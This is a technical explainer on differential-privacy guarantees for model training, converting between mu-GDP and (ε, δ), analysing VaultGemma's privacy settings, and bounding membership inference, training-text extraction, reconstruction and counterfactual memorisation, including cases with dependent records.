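Both methods in this section also assume that the developer sampled each batch independently, so a mu computed with either one does not apply to a run that shuffled its data. Most training software shuffles the dataset and works through it in order, because this is faster and gives batches of equal size, and developers now commonly report the guarantee as if they had sampled independently. Chua and colleagues proved lower bounds on the privacy loss from shuffling and found that, for strong guarantees, shuffling needs considerably more noise than independent sampling does.

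### The smallest mu that fits, and how well it fits

Gomez and colleagues turn the accountant's curve into a value of mu. The curve consists of straight segments that meet at corners (α, β), where α is the false positive rate and β is the lowest possible miss rate. A Gaussian curve passes on or below a corner if mu is at least Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β), so the smallest mu that works for all of them is

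mu* = max over corners of Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

Checking the corners is enough because the Gaussian curve is convex. If it lies below both ends of a straight segment, it lies below the whole segment. The calculation takes microseconds once the accountant has run. Because the Gaussian curve for mu* lies under the piecewise-linear curve, mu* errs on the side of overstating the risk.

Even a safe mu* makes the training look less private than it is if the true curve touches the Gaussian curve at one corner and is far above it elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues measure this misfit by regret, the smallest κ such that shifting the true curve left by κ and down by κ puts it on or below the Gaussian curve everywhere. Regret is also how much lower the best attacker's chance of giving a wrong answer is under the Gaussian curve than under the true one, at the prior probability of membership that makes this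 difference largest. They treat a regret below 0.01 as a good fit, since mu* then overstates the largest gap between TPR and FPR by at most two percentage points.

Two percentage points is a large difference at an FPR of 0.1 per cent, though. Because regret measures absolute differences, a curve could pass the test and still have a mu* that overstates the highest TPR several times over at low FPRs. Gomez and colleagues address this by also plotting the curves on logarithmic scales, and in their examples the fit is close at low FPRs too.

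Their main example is the image classifier with the TPR limit of 61 per cent at 10 per cent FPR. Its developers trained it on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4, and each batch contained about a third of the 50,000 images. The accountant gives mu* = 1.57 with a regret of about 0.001. A table in the same paper lists the run under mu = 1.3, but 1.57 is consistent with the 61 per cent limit, and the central-limit formula gives 1.56. That formula is accurate here because, with this much noise, each step reveals little.

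Gomez and colleagues swept over noise levels, sampling rates and numbers of steps. They propose a rule of thumb, observed but not proved, that regret stays below 0.01 for any DP-SGD run with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. More noise and more steps both improve the fit, but the effect of the sampling rate is less regular.

### Converting between mu and (ε, δ)

Any value of mu implies a whole family of (ε, δ) guarantees. For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value of TPR − e^ε·FPR that any attack can reach. Against the pair N(0,1) and N(mu,1), the best attack answers "present" when the likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε, which happens when the number drawn exceeds ε/mu + mu/2. Substituting this threshold gives

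δ = Φ(−ε/mu + mu/2) − e^ε·Φ(−ε/mu − mu/2).

Gomez and colleagues solve this for mu at commonly reported values.

| ε | mu if δ = 10⁻⁵ | mu if δ = 10⁻⁶ | mu if δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.54 |

An ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is a stronger guarantee than an ε of 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, though this is hard to tell from the pairs alone. Developers often choose δ based on dataset size, so published ε values are frequently not comparable.

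The table works only for algorithms whose trade-off curve is Gaussian or close to it. A single (ε, δ) pair with δ > 0 does not imply any finite mu without more information about the algorithm. Gomez and colleagues prove this by considering an FPR of zero. An (ε, δ) guarantee permits an algorithm that publishes the target record with probability δ. An attacker who answers "present" only on seeing the record then has a TPR of δ and an FPR of zero. Under mu-GDP, an attack with an FPR of zero must have a TPR of zero for any finite mu. If δ is exactly zero, the conversion is possible but overstates what an attacker can do. For example, ε = 2 guarantees only mu = 2.36.

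### VaultGemma's mu

*VaultGemma* reports 100,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 0.6143, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The run used 250 times as many steps as the rule of thumb requires, but less than a third of the required noise. Its developers used an accountant from Google's differential privacy library and did not publish a mu. The values of mu below are therefore calculated from the published settings.

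VaultGemma's developers did sample records independently, with one adjustment. Independent sampling gives batches of varying size, which Google's chips handle badly, so the developers padded small batches with blanks and would have dropped records at random from any batch that was too large. Chua and colleagues, who proposed this method, account for it by adding T(1 + e^ε) times the probability of an oversized batch to δ. VaultGemma was trained on 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time in 64 rounds per step, so a batch had room for 524,288 sequences, nearly nine standard deviations above the expected size. This adds about 10⁻¹² to δ, or one per cent of the published value.

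The sampling rate depends on the number of sequences, which the developers do not state. The training data has about 13 trillion tokens. In sequences of 1,024, that is 12.7 billion records, so q is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ and a typical record enters about four batches over the whole run. The central-limit formula then gives

mu ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ × √(100,000 × 13.15) ≈ 0.047.

If the developers instead set δ to one divided by the number of records (about 9.1 billion), as some do, the formula gives 0.065. The result is close to 0.05 with either choice of δ.

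The conversion formula gives a very different mu, about 0.33, for a Gaussian mechanism with exactly the published pair. Without an assumption about the shape of the curve, the pair does not imply any finite mu.

| Basis | mu | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Central-limit formula | 0.047 | 1.1% |
| Gaussian curve matched to the published pair | 0.33 | 2.3% |
| Published pair alone | none | 7.4% |

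These numbers differ because they describe different parts of the same curve. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the attacker's evidence comes from many weak hints combined. The central-limit formula handles this case well, so 1.1 per cent is close to the true value. A δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ concerns attacks with an FPR between one in 10 billion and one in 100 billion, where nearly all the evidence comes from single revealing steps.

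If the record is in a batch and the noise pushes x up by a further 5.4 standard deviations, x is 7 standard deviations above zero and R is about 24,000. This one step nearly doubles the odds that the record was in the training data. Such a step happens in about one training run in six million. A Gaussian curve that is low enough at the extreme end to allow for such steps is too low in the middle. Describing VaultGemma by mu = 0.33 would give a regret of more than 0.05, over five times the limit that Gomez and colleagues suggest.

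A simple attack shows how the required mu rises as the FPR falls. The attacker looks only at the largest of the 100,000 values of x and answers "present" if it exceeds c standard deviations. The FPR is about T·Φ(−c). The TPR is larger by about qT·Φ(1/σ − c), the chance that a batch containing the record produced the large value. Each pair of rates sets a minimum for mu, and a better attack could raise that minimum a little.

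| FPR | TPR of the simple attack | mu must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.45 in 100,000 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.2 in 100 million | 0.20 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 9.7 in 100 billion | 0.34 |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 47 in a quadrillion | 0.49 |

### Why no small mu holds exactly

The required mu keeps rising as the FPR falls further. For any run with random batches, it approaches √T/σ, the value for a record that enters every batch, because this can happen by chance with probability q^T.

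Such a remote possibility counts because the attacker can set a very high threshold. Suppose the attacker adds up all T values of x and rescales the total to have a standard deviation of 1. Without the record, the result comes from N(0,1). If the record was in every batch, which has probability q^T, the result comes from N(√T/σ, 1). For a threshold t, the FPR is therefore Φ(−t) and the TPR is at least q^T·Φ(√T/σ − t). The factor q^T is tiny but fixed, while the tail of a normal distribution falls proportionally faster as t grows. At large enough t, even a tiny shift in the threshold changes the probability by more than a factor of q^T. The factor then has almost no effect on Φ⁻¹(TPR), and Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR) approaches √T/σ. It can't go higher, because sampling never makes the guarantee worse than using every record at every step.

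The limit for VaultGemma is 515, so under the literal definition of mu-GDP, its training run is 515-GDP and does not satisfy the definition for any smaller mu. The limit for the CIFAR-10 classifier is 4.76, although the published value is 1.57.

This is mostly a problem of wording. The chance that a given record entered all of VaultGemma's batches is a decimal with almost 439,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Even the more moderate part of the tail matters little for membership inference. At an FPR of one in 100 million, mu has to be four times what the central-limit formula gives, but the simple attack still finds only about three of every 100 million members. Someone testing a million documents has no use for an FPR that low. The tail could matter more for extraction, since the baseline probability for a long, distinctive passage can be below one in a quadrillion.

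Privacy accounting methods cut off the tail. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) describes a calculation for sampled Gaussian noise that ignores values of x beyond ±100, bounds the probability of such values, and treats it as a chance of failure. Gopi and colleagues include a similar error term in δ. Their program also does not accept a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ or less, because ordinary computer arithmetic becomes unreliable for probabilities not far below that.

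This approach is sound for an (ε, δ) guarantee, where the failure probability just makes δ slightly larger. It doesn't work for mu, because allowing any nonzero probability of outright failure rules out every finite mu. Gomez and colleagues treat the accountant's curve as exact up to arithmetic precision, so their mu* is best understood as a bound only for the FPRs that the accountant can resolve, excluding the rest of the tail. The omission hardly matters with σ = 9.4, but for a run like VaultGemma's, mu* depends heavily on where the accountant stops. A developer who publishes a mu* should therefore state the lowest FPR it covers.

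### The cost in model quality

A smaller mu makes a model less accurate, by an amount that varies with the task. In the digit classifiers of Bu and colleagues, accuracy fell only from 98.0 to 95.0 per cent as mu went from 4.78 to 0.23. In results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.4 per cent at ε = 8 to 56.8 per cent at ε = 1. When the developers first trained the classifier without privacy on a separate collection of images, accuracy fell only from 96.7 to 94.7 per cent, because a classifier can learn most of the general features of images from data that doesn't need protection.

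VaultGemma was trained privately from the start, because its developers wanted the guarantee to cover all of its training. Noise in the *average* gradient hurts a model, and that noise is proportional to σ divided by the batch size, so they used very large batches and shortened the sequences to keep the computation manageable. Larger batches also raise q, and therefore mu, but q stayed small because there were billions of records to sample from. The results on four standard tests, in per cent, are below. Guessing would score about 25 on ARC-E and HellaSwag, and 33 on SIQA.

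| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between them. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also compare VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many weights. They gave each model the titles of Wikipedia articles and had it write the articles. Another language model then split the results into single claims and checked each one against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported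 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims, 50.3 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's and 50.4 per cent of Gemma 3 1B's.

GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent on the same topics, even though all of the articles were written after its training data ended. VaultGemma did no better, although it had probably seen them. On articles about artificial intelligence, many of them about products that did not exist in 2019, VaultGemma scored 43.2 per cent and GPT-2 scored 27.7. So VaultGemma did learn newer facts, but fewer than the non-private models, and it made false statements where it lacked the facts.

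Ramesh and colleagues found a likely cause of errors in models that they fine-tuned (trained further on new text) with differential privacy. These models spread their predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the guarantee has to hide any fact that appears in only one record, whether it is a patient's diagnosis or the date of a battle.

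Facts that appear many times should be easier to learn. Ramesh and colleagues tested this by adding invented facts to the training data of a small GPT-2 model. With σ of 0.7 or more, which meant ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and its thresholds can't be applied directly to VaultGemma, because VaultGemma's developers spread a similar amount of noise over half a million sequences at every step.

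## From membership inference to extraction of training text

The Gaussian curve that limits membership inference also limits extraction, because anyone who can extract a record can use the extraction as a membership test. How much protection the curve gives depends on how likely a model that never trained on the record is to produce it anyway, and for some texts this baseline is high.

### What counts as extraction

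Most published measurements are of discoverable extraction, in which the tester prompts the model with the first tokens of a training example and checks whether it continues with exactly the tokens that follow. The model usually picks its most probable token at every step (greedy sampling), so a prompt always gets the same continuation and the test gives a yes-or-no result.

Ordinary users get something different. The software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the same prompt gives different replies. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore define (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage meets the definition if n independent attempts with the same prompt have a probability of at least p of producing the exact continuation at least once. If one attempt succeeds with probability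 p_z, all n fail with probability (1 − p_z)^n, so the condition is

1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p.

One pass through the passage gives the probability that the model assigns to each correct token in turn, and p_z is the product of these probabilities, so there is no need to run the n attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to models that fill in a passage over a series of sampling steps. A looser version of the definition also accepts continuations within a chosen distance of the original.

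The definition of extraction affects how much text counts as extractable. For one passage, the open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked it second. Greedy sampling chose the wrong token at that point and never returned to the text. Random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2 per cent of the time, so an attacker with 14 attempts has a better than 90 per cent chance of generating it at least once. On 10,000 Enron emails from the training data, greedy sampling extracted 1.3 per cent from Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited random attempts could reach 9.04 per cent.

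An untargeted attacker generates a large amount of text without seeking any particular passage, hoping that some of it is training data. At the other extreme, *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the training algorithm, the final weights and every training record except one. The attacker tries to reconstruct the missing record, and succeeds if the guess is close enough by some agreed measure. Nobody attacking a real language model knows that much, but a limit on this attacker's success also applies to weaker attackers.

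### The extraction inequality

Suppose we fix a text and an attack before training starts, for example a particular prompt and a single reply. Let the baseline b be the chance that the attack gets the text from a model trained without the record, and let s be the chance that it does so from a model trained with it. Both are averages over the randomness of training and of sampling the reply.

Now use the attack as a membership test, answering "present" if the text comes out and "absent" if it doesn't. The false positive rate of this test is b and its true positive rate is s. If every trade-off function of the training algorithm lies on or above a curve f (a guarantee called f-differential privacy, or f-DP), the miss rate 1 − s is at least f(b). Therefore

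s ≤ 1 − f(b), which for mu-GDP is s ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + mu).

Prompting is post-processing, so the inequality holds for any prompt and any sampling method. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that the inequality is equivalent to f-DP when applied to every possible event.

Suppose a record contains a random nine-digit number and the attacker gets one guess. If the model never saw the record, the chance of success, averaged over the possible numbers, is 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to −6.0 on the standard normal curve. With mu = 1, training on the record can raise that value to at most −5.0, which corresponds to a chance of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. This is 290 times the baseline, but still only about one in 3.4 million. For a sentence that the model would have completed correctly half the time without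 training on it, the chance can rise to 84 per cent, a much larger increase in percentage points but less than a doubling.

| Baseline | Highest chance at mu = 0.5 | mu = 1 | mu = 2 | mu = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3% | 4% |
| 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |

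Setting mu = 3, which Dong and colleagues call basically non-private, does almost nothing against membership inference. But a long, distinctive passage with a baseline of one in a quadrillion still has at most a four-in-ten-million chance of being extracted. A developer who only cares about extraction can therefore add much less noise, provided the baseline really is that low. If the attacker already knows five digits of a nine-digit number, the baseline is 10⁻⁴ and the limit at mu = 3 is 24 per cent.

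For VaultGemma, a single mu describes the far tail poorly, so it is safer to use the published ε and δ. The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy gives s ≤ e^ε·b + δ. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of extracting the nine-digit number in one guess is at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. For the passage with a baseline of one in a quadrillion, the limit is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly all of which comes from δ.

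### When the attacker has to guess the record

In these examples, the tester knows the text and only checks whether it appears. A real attacker may have only a rough idea of what the record says. Kulynych and colleagues cover this case with a general theorem that assumes the attacker knows all the other records, D.

Chance picks the target record z from a distribution P, which represents what the attacker believes about it. The developer trains a model θ on D and z together, and the attacker uses θ to produce an answer. A score q(z, θ) between 0 and 1 rates that answer. For exact reconstruction, the score is 1 if the answer is z and 0 otherwise. The baseline is the highest average score that any single answer, fixed before seeing the model, could get. The theorem is

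success ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

where success is the attacker's average score. The proof has three steps:

1. Hold z fixed. By the extraction inequality, the average score with z in the training data is at most 1 − f(the average score with z left out). This also works for scores between 0 and 1, because a membership test can answer "present" with a probability equal to the score.
2. Average both sides over z. The function 1 − f is concave, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average score.
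3. That average score now concerns models trained on D alone, and such a model is no guide to which z chance picked. Whatever answer the attacker gets from it does no better on average than the best fixed answer. Since 1 − f never decreases, replacing the average score with the baseline can only raise the limit.

Stopping after step 2 gives a valid bound whose baseline is this attack's success rate on models trained without the target. That baseline is never higher than the success rate of the best fixed guess, so the bound is at least as tight, but measuring the baseline requires training those models. Using the best fixed guess avoids the training but requires an assumption about what the attacker believes.

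Specifying P is hard for text because P must account for everything the other records reveal about z. For example, if another page in the training data lists a phone number, we cannot model its digits as random.

Kulynych and colleagues warn that a developer could make the risk look small by assuming too low a baseline. For a model trained on medical records, an attacker who targets nobody in particular might guess a patient's HIV status from how common HIV is in the population. A journalist who has looked up the patient starts from a better guess. A developer can avoid choosing a baseline by reporting the largest possible rise over all baselines, which is 2Φ(mu/2) − 1, the same as the largest advantage in membership inference. For mu = 1 it is 38 percentage points. This figure is safe to publish, but it greatly overstates the risk of an attacker guessing a nine-digit number, for which the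 baseline is very low.

### Repeated prompting

The inequality also covers an attacker who tries many times, because sending a thousand prompts and searching the replies counts as a single procedure applied to the model. The extra prompts raise the baseline, so with 1,000 different guesses at the nine-digit number, the baseline is 10⁻⁶ and the limit at mu = 1 is 8.7 × 10⁻⁵. Making a thousand times as many guesses raises the limit by a factor of only about 300, because the ratio of the limit to the baseline shrinks as the baseline grows.

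Without the model, an attacker needs 500 million guesses for an even chance of finding the number. With it, the attacker needs at least 159 million guesses if mu is 1, 23 million if mu is 2 and 1.35 million if mu is 3. Making many guesses only helps an attacker who can recognise the right one, and Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues point out that people can often check a phone number or a credit card number by other means. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit the number of prompts, but nobody can limit them for a model with public weights, like VaultGemma.

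Real text has no baseline as exact as 10⁻⁹, so Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues approximated one by testing Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that was not in its training data. They counted a passage as extracted if there was at least a 90 per cent chance that the attempts would produce it. With 500,000 attempts per passage, they could extract 4.4 per cent of the Enron training emails and 0.3 per cent of the unseen ones. When they lowered the required probability to 10 per cent, the rate for unseen emails stayed at practically zero up to 50,000 attempts.

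The baseline rises with repeated attempts, but very slowly for most of these emails, so nearly all of the Enron extractions must come from training. The comparison is only approximate because spam and office email are not equally predictable. A proper baseline would test the same Enron emails on a second model trained without them.

### Counting over many records

An untargeted attacker may accept any training record. The inequality bounds the probability of extracting each record separately, and expectations add even when the extractions are dependent. The expected number of extracted records is therefore at most the sum of Φ(Φ⁻¹(bᵢ) + mu) over all records, where bᵢ is the baseline probability of extracting record i from a model trained on all the other records.

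Suppose a million people's records each contain a different random nine-digit number, and an attacker gets 1,000 guesses at each number. If nothing leaks from the records, the attacker can expect to find one number. At mu = 1, the attacker can expect to find at most 87.

For VaultGemma, summing the (ε, δ) limits over about 12.7 billion training sequences bounds the expected number of extracted sequences at 7.4 times the number the model would have produced without training on them, plus 1.4 from δ. The 1.4 is probably far too high, because δ describes the tail loosely at such low baseline probabilities. It still shows why developers who train on billions of records need such a small δ.

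The sum doesn't determine how the extractions are spread over training runs. An expected count of 87 could mean 87 numbers in every run, or 87,000 in one run out of a thousand and none in the others. A single draw of the noise might expose many records together, so multiplying the limits for individual records doesn't give a limit on the probability of extracting them all in the same run.

With mu = 1 and one guess at each of two of the nine-digit numbers, the probability of guessing both is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(10⁻¹⁸) + 2), or about 7 × 10⁻¹². This limit comes from removing the two records one at a time, with each removal shifting the joint baseline of 10⁻¹⁸ by one standard deviation. Multiplying the two separate limits would incorrectly give about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is more than 80 times smaller. For k records the shift is k × mu, so the guarantee soon becomes worthless as k grows. Kulynych and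 colleagues encounter this problem when they bound properties of a whole dataset, because the number of records to replace is then the size of the dataset.

### Earlier bounds on reconstruction

Balle and colleagues generalised earlier bounds of the form used here, in which a baseline and a privacy guarantee together limit success. For ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, success is at most e^ε times the baseline. For training with Gaussian noise they used Rényi differential privacy, which limits averages of powers of the likelihood ratio. In terms of mu, their bound for Gaussian noise is

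success ≤ exp(−(√(ln(1/baseline)) − mu/√2)²),

as long as mu²/2 is less than ln(1/baseline). Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*, replaced this with 1 − f(baseline), which for Gaussian noise is the formula with Φ. The table compares the two at mu = 1.

| Baseline | Rényi bound | 1 − f(baseline) |
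|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 52% | 39% |
| 50% | 98% | 84% |

The newer bound is lower because the trade-off function describes the best possible test at each false positive rate, while Rényi differential privacy discards some of that information. With a lower bound, training can meet the same privacy requirement with less noise, which can make the model more accurate. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and required that no reconstruction attack gain more than 15 percentage points over its baseline. Meeting this requirement under the Rényi analysis took so much noise that the model's accuracy was only 52 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under the f-DP analysis.

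Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, used simulation to compute a bound on reconstruction directly from the noise, sampling rate and number of steps. They also built an attack to test how closely the bound could be approached. The attacker has a shortlist of ten images, one of which was in the training data, and sees the noisy gradient from every step. The attacker subtracts the contributions of the known records from these gradients, then measures how well the remainder aligns with the gradient each candidate would have produced, and guesses the candidate that aligns best. For an image classifier trained with every record in every batch, the attack's success rate nearly equalled the bound.

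They then varied the sampling rate and adjusted the noise so that every run had the same guarantee, ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a sampling rate of 0.99, the bound on the attack's success rate was about 35 per cent, and the attack reached 32 per cent. At a rate of 0.01, the bound was about 20 per cent, and the attack reached 15 per cent. Random guessing from the shortlist succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so the attacker's maximum possible gain over guessing was about 2.5 times as large at the higher sampling rate, even though the published guarantee was the same.

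Kaissis and colleagues explain that two runs can share an (ε, δ) pair but have different trade-off curves everywhere else. The pair describes a rare event, while the shortlist attack depends on the height of the curve at a false positive rate of 10 per cent. At that point, the run with the high sampling rate behaves like mu = 0.92, the value the conversion formula gives for the pair, and the other run behaves like mu = 0.44.

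Publishing mu instead of the pair would not have revealed the difference. A valid mu must bound the whole curve, including the point the pair describes, so it must be at least 0.92 for both runs. These runs had 100 steps, fewer than the 400 that Gomez and colleagues give as a rule of thumb for when one mu fits well. An auditor assessing extraction from runs like these needs the full curve.

Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, bound the size of the attacker's error rather than the chance of success. They treat the record as an unknown quantity that the attacker estimates from the model. In one of their examples, the secret is a number between 0 and 100. A guarantee too weak to hide membership well still leaves the attacker's estimate with a standard deviation of almost 20, which is reassuring if the number is someone's age.

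The simplest form of their bound covers only unbiased attacks, whose guesses are right on average whatever the record is. Bourne and Allison (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* that this excludes attackers who use prior knowledge. Their own bound covers every attacker by combining a limit on how much information training reveals with an estimate of how unpredictable the data is. It assumes that the records are independent, and they tested it on images.

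Neither approach is easy to apply to language models, because most of an attacker's information is prior knowledge of the language, and average squared error means little for a passage of text. A bound on the chance of recovering the exact words is more suitable.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Extraction is all or nothing, but a model may have learned something from a record without being able to recite it. Counterfactual memorisation measures this as the change in a model's score on a record caused by training on that record. The score could be the share of the record's tokens that the model predicts correctly. If S(z, θ) is the score of model θ on record z, then

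mem(z) = average of S(z, θ) over models trained with z − average of S(z, θ) over models trained without z.

A licence text that appears on thousands of websites gets a high score whether or not a particular copy is in the training data, so its counterfactual memorisation is close to zero. A strange paragraph from a single diary could have high counterfactual memorisation even if no prompt would extract it.

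In an appendix, Kulynych and colleagues prove that this quantity can't exceed the largest advantage in membership inference, as long as the score always lies between 0 and 1. Under mu-GDP the limit is therefore

mem(z) ≤ 2Φ(mu/2) − 1.

The proof applies the extraction inequality to the average scores with and without the record z. Kulynych and colleagues compare training with z to training with another record in its place, which requires a guarantee for replacing records. With a guarantee for adding or removing one record, the comparison is between training with z and training without it, as in the definition above.

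The inequality gives a tighter limit if the average score without the record is known. When a model trained without a record predicts on average 40 per cent of that record's tokens correctly, training on the record under mu = 1 can raise the average to at most 77 per cent. For VaultGemma, the central-limit estimate of mu is about 0.05, which limits the rise to about two percentage points on any record. The published (ε, δ) pair alone would allow a rise of up to 76 points.

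The usual training loss can't serve as a score because it has no upper limit, so a tester would first have to cap it or convert it into a probability. Measuring counterfactual memorisation also requires averaging over many training runs of the same model, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

### VaultGemma's extraction test

VaultGemma reproduced no training text in a test of discoverable extraction that used 50-token prompts and 50-token targets from about a million training samples. According to *VaultGemma*, the developers spread the samples evenly across the data sources. They counted both exact matches and approximate ones, which differed from the target by an edit distance of up to 10 per cent. Every non-private Gemma model produced such matches at a detectable rate.

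Newer Gemma models had lower memorization rates than older ones, which the developers attribute to changes in architecture and training recipe. VaultGemma used the older recipe from Gemma 2, so those changes can't explain its rate of zero. Its weaker abilities might explain part of the result, since a model has to predict 50 tokens in a row to reproduce a passage. A non-private model with the same test scores as VaultGemma would have been a useful control.

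If a million random samples produced no successes, we could be 95 per cent confident that this attack works on fewer than about three sequences in a million. VaultGemma trained on about 12.7 billion sequences, so the attack could still work on as many as 38,000 of them. The model might reproduce others only after many attempts. On the Enron emails, for example, greedy sampling missed about six in seven of the passages that Pythia 2.8B would eventually have produced.

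The count is also very weak evidence about mu. If all million targets had a baseline of 10⁻¹⁵, the expected number of successes under mu = 3 would be at most 0.4, so the test would find nothing at least 60 per cent of the time. A training procedure with almost no protection against membership inference could easily pass. Discoverable extraction can detect severe memorisation, as it did in the other Gemma models, but it can't distinguish a mu of 0.05 from a mu of 3.

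The result is more informative about repeated text, for which the guarantee is weaker because it applies to each copy as a separate record. Some documents appeared up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data. If the samples included any of them, the model did not reproduce those either.

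## Dependent training examples and the choice of what counts as one record

A document that appears seven times in VaultGemma's training data counts as seven records. The guarantee compares training on all seven copies with training on six, which is little help to someone who wants to know whether the model reveals the document. Under mu-GDP, no attack can beat the Gaussian curve for any two datasets that differ in one record. People often confuse this theorem with the claim that nobody can tell from the model whether the developer used a particular person's information.

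The theorem doesn't require the records to be independent. In Dong and colleagues' definition, the two datasets are fixed lists and the only randomness comes from training, so the records can be copies of one another, replies to one another or chapters of one book. The proof for DP-SGD doesn't depend on how the records are related either, because clipping limits each record's gradient whatever else is in the batch.

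### Where the everyday reading fails

The everyday reading needs more than the theorem. Suppose Alice once wrote a post on a forum. The reasoning that is supposed to reassure her goes like this:

1. The training algorithm is mu-GDP with a small mu, and one post is one record.
2. If the developer had left out Alice's post, the rest of the training data would have been the same.
3. No other record contains what the post reveals about Alice.
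4. Therefore a model trained with Alice's information is almost impossible to tell from a model trained without it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a privacy proof can establish the premise about mu. But if posts enter the training set together, the rest of the data would have been different without Alice's record, and if people quote or discuss her, other records also contain her information. In both cases, the datasets with and without her information differ by more than one record, so mu no longer describes how hard they are to tell apart.

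Suppose the forum has 1,000 posts and the developer collected either all of them or none. The attacker knows that the rest of the dataset has 50,000 posts. The algorithm publishes the number of posts in its dataset, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 10, instead of training a model. One post changes the count by 1, so the algorithm is 0.1-GDP. If the two possible datasets differed by only one post, an attack with an FPR of 1 per cent could have a TPR of at most 1.3 per cent.

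The published number will be close to either 50,000 or 51,000. These values are 100 standard deviations apart, so an attacker who sets the threshold at 50,500 is practically never wrong. If the attacker learns that the forum was in the data, they also know that Alice's post was.

This doesn't violate the theorem, which compares a dataset of 51,000 posts with one of 50,999. If Alice had deleted her post before the developer collected the forum, the attacker would still have said "present", and would have been wrong. That false positive never occurs in the example because the developer never collects only 999 of the forum's 1,000 posts. The theorem limits what Alice's own post adds to the evidence, but the attacker can still infer its presence from the other 999.

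### A membership game with dependent records

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) tested this problem on real data. In its game, the challenger picks one of several populations at random, such as the patients of one hospital, and draws the whole training set from it. The attacker then receives either a record from the training set or a record from a different population. The record alone doesn't help the attacker tell which, because the attacker doesn't know which population the challenger picked.

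They trained small neural networks with differential privacy on tables of personal data. One task was to predict from census answers whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The attacks were standard, mostly based on the model's loss, and did not deliberately use the dependence. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the members and non-members together, split them again at random, and repeated the training and the attacks.

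In the most extreme experiment, a clustering algorithm split the census records into two dissimilar groups. The researchers trained models on 10,000 people from one group and used 10,000 from the other as non-members. For ε of 1 or more, the attacks' advantage came close to the maximum of 1, whereas in the ordinary game an ε of 1 limits it to 0.46.

Natural divisions had a smaller effect. Attacks on heart-disease data from four hospitals did better when one hospital supplied all the members than when the researchers mixed the hospitals. The increase was modest for a health region in Texas. Even with the hospitals mixed, the attacks' advantage on the small heart datasets slightly exceeded the theoretical limit. Humphries and colleagues suspect this happened because they split a fixed set of patients into members and non-members, which itself creates a slight dependence.

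They also varied the share of men in the census training set. When they trained only on women with ε = 0.01, the attack had about the same advantage as against a model trained without differential privacy on equal numbers of men and women. But when the training set was mostly men, the attack could do worse than random guessing, because the models still predicted women's incomes more accurately.

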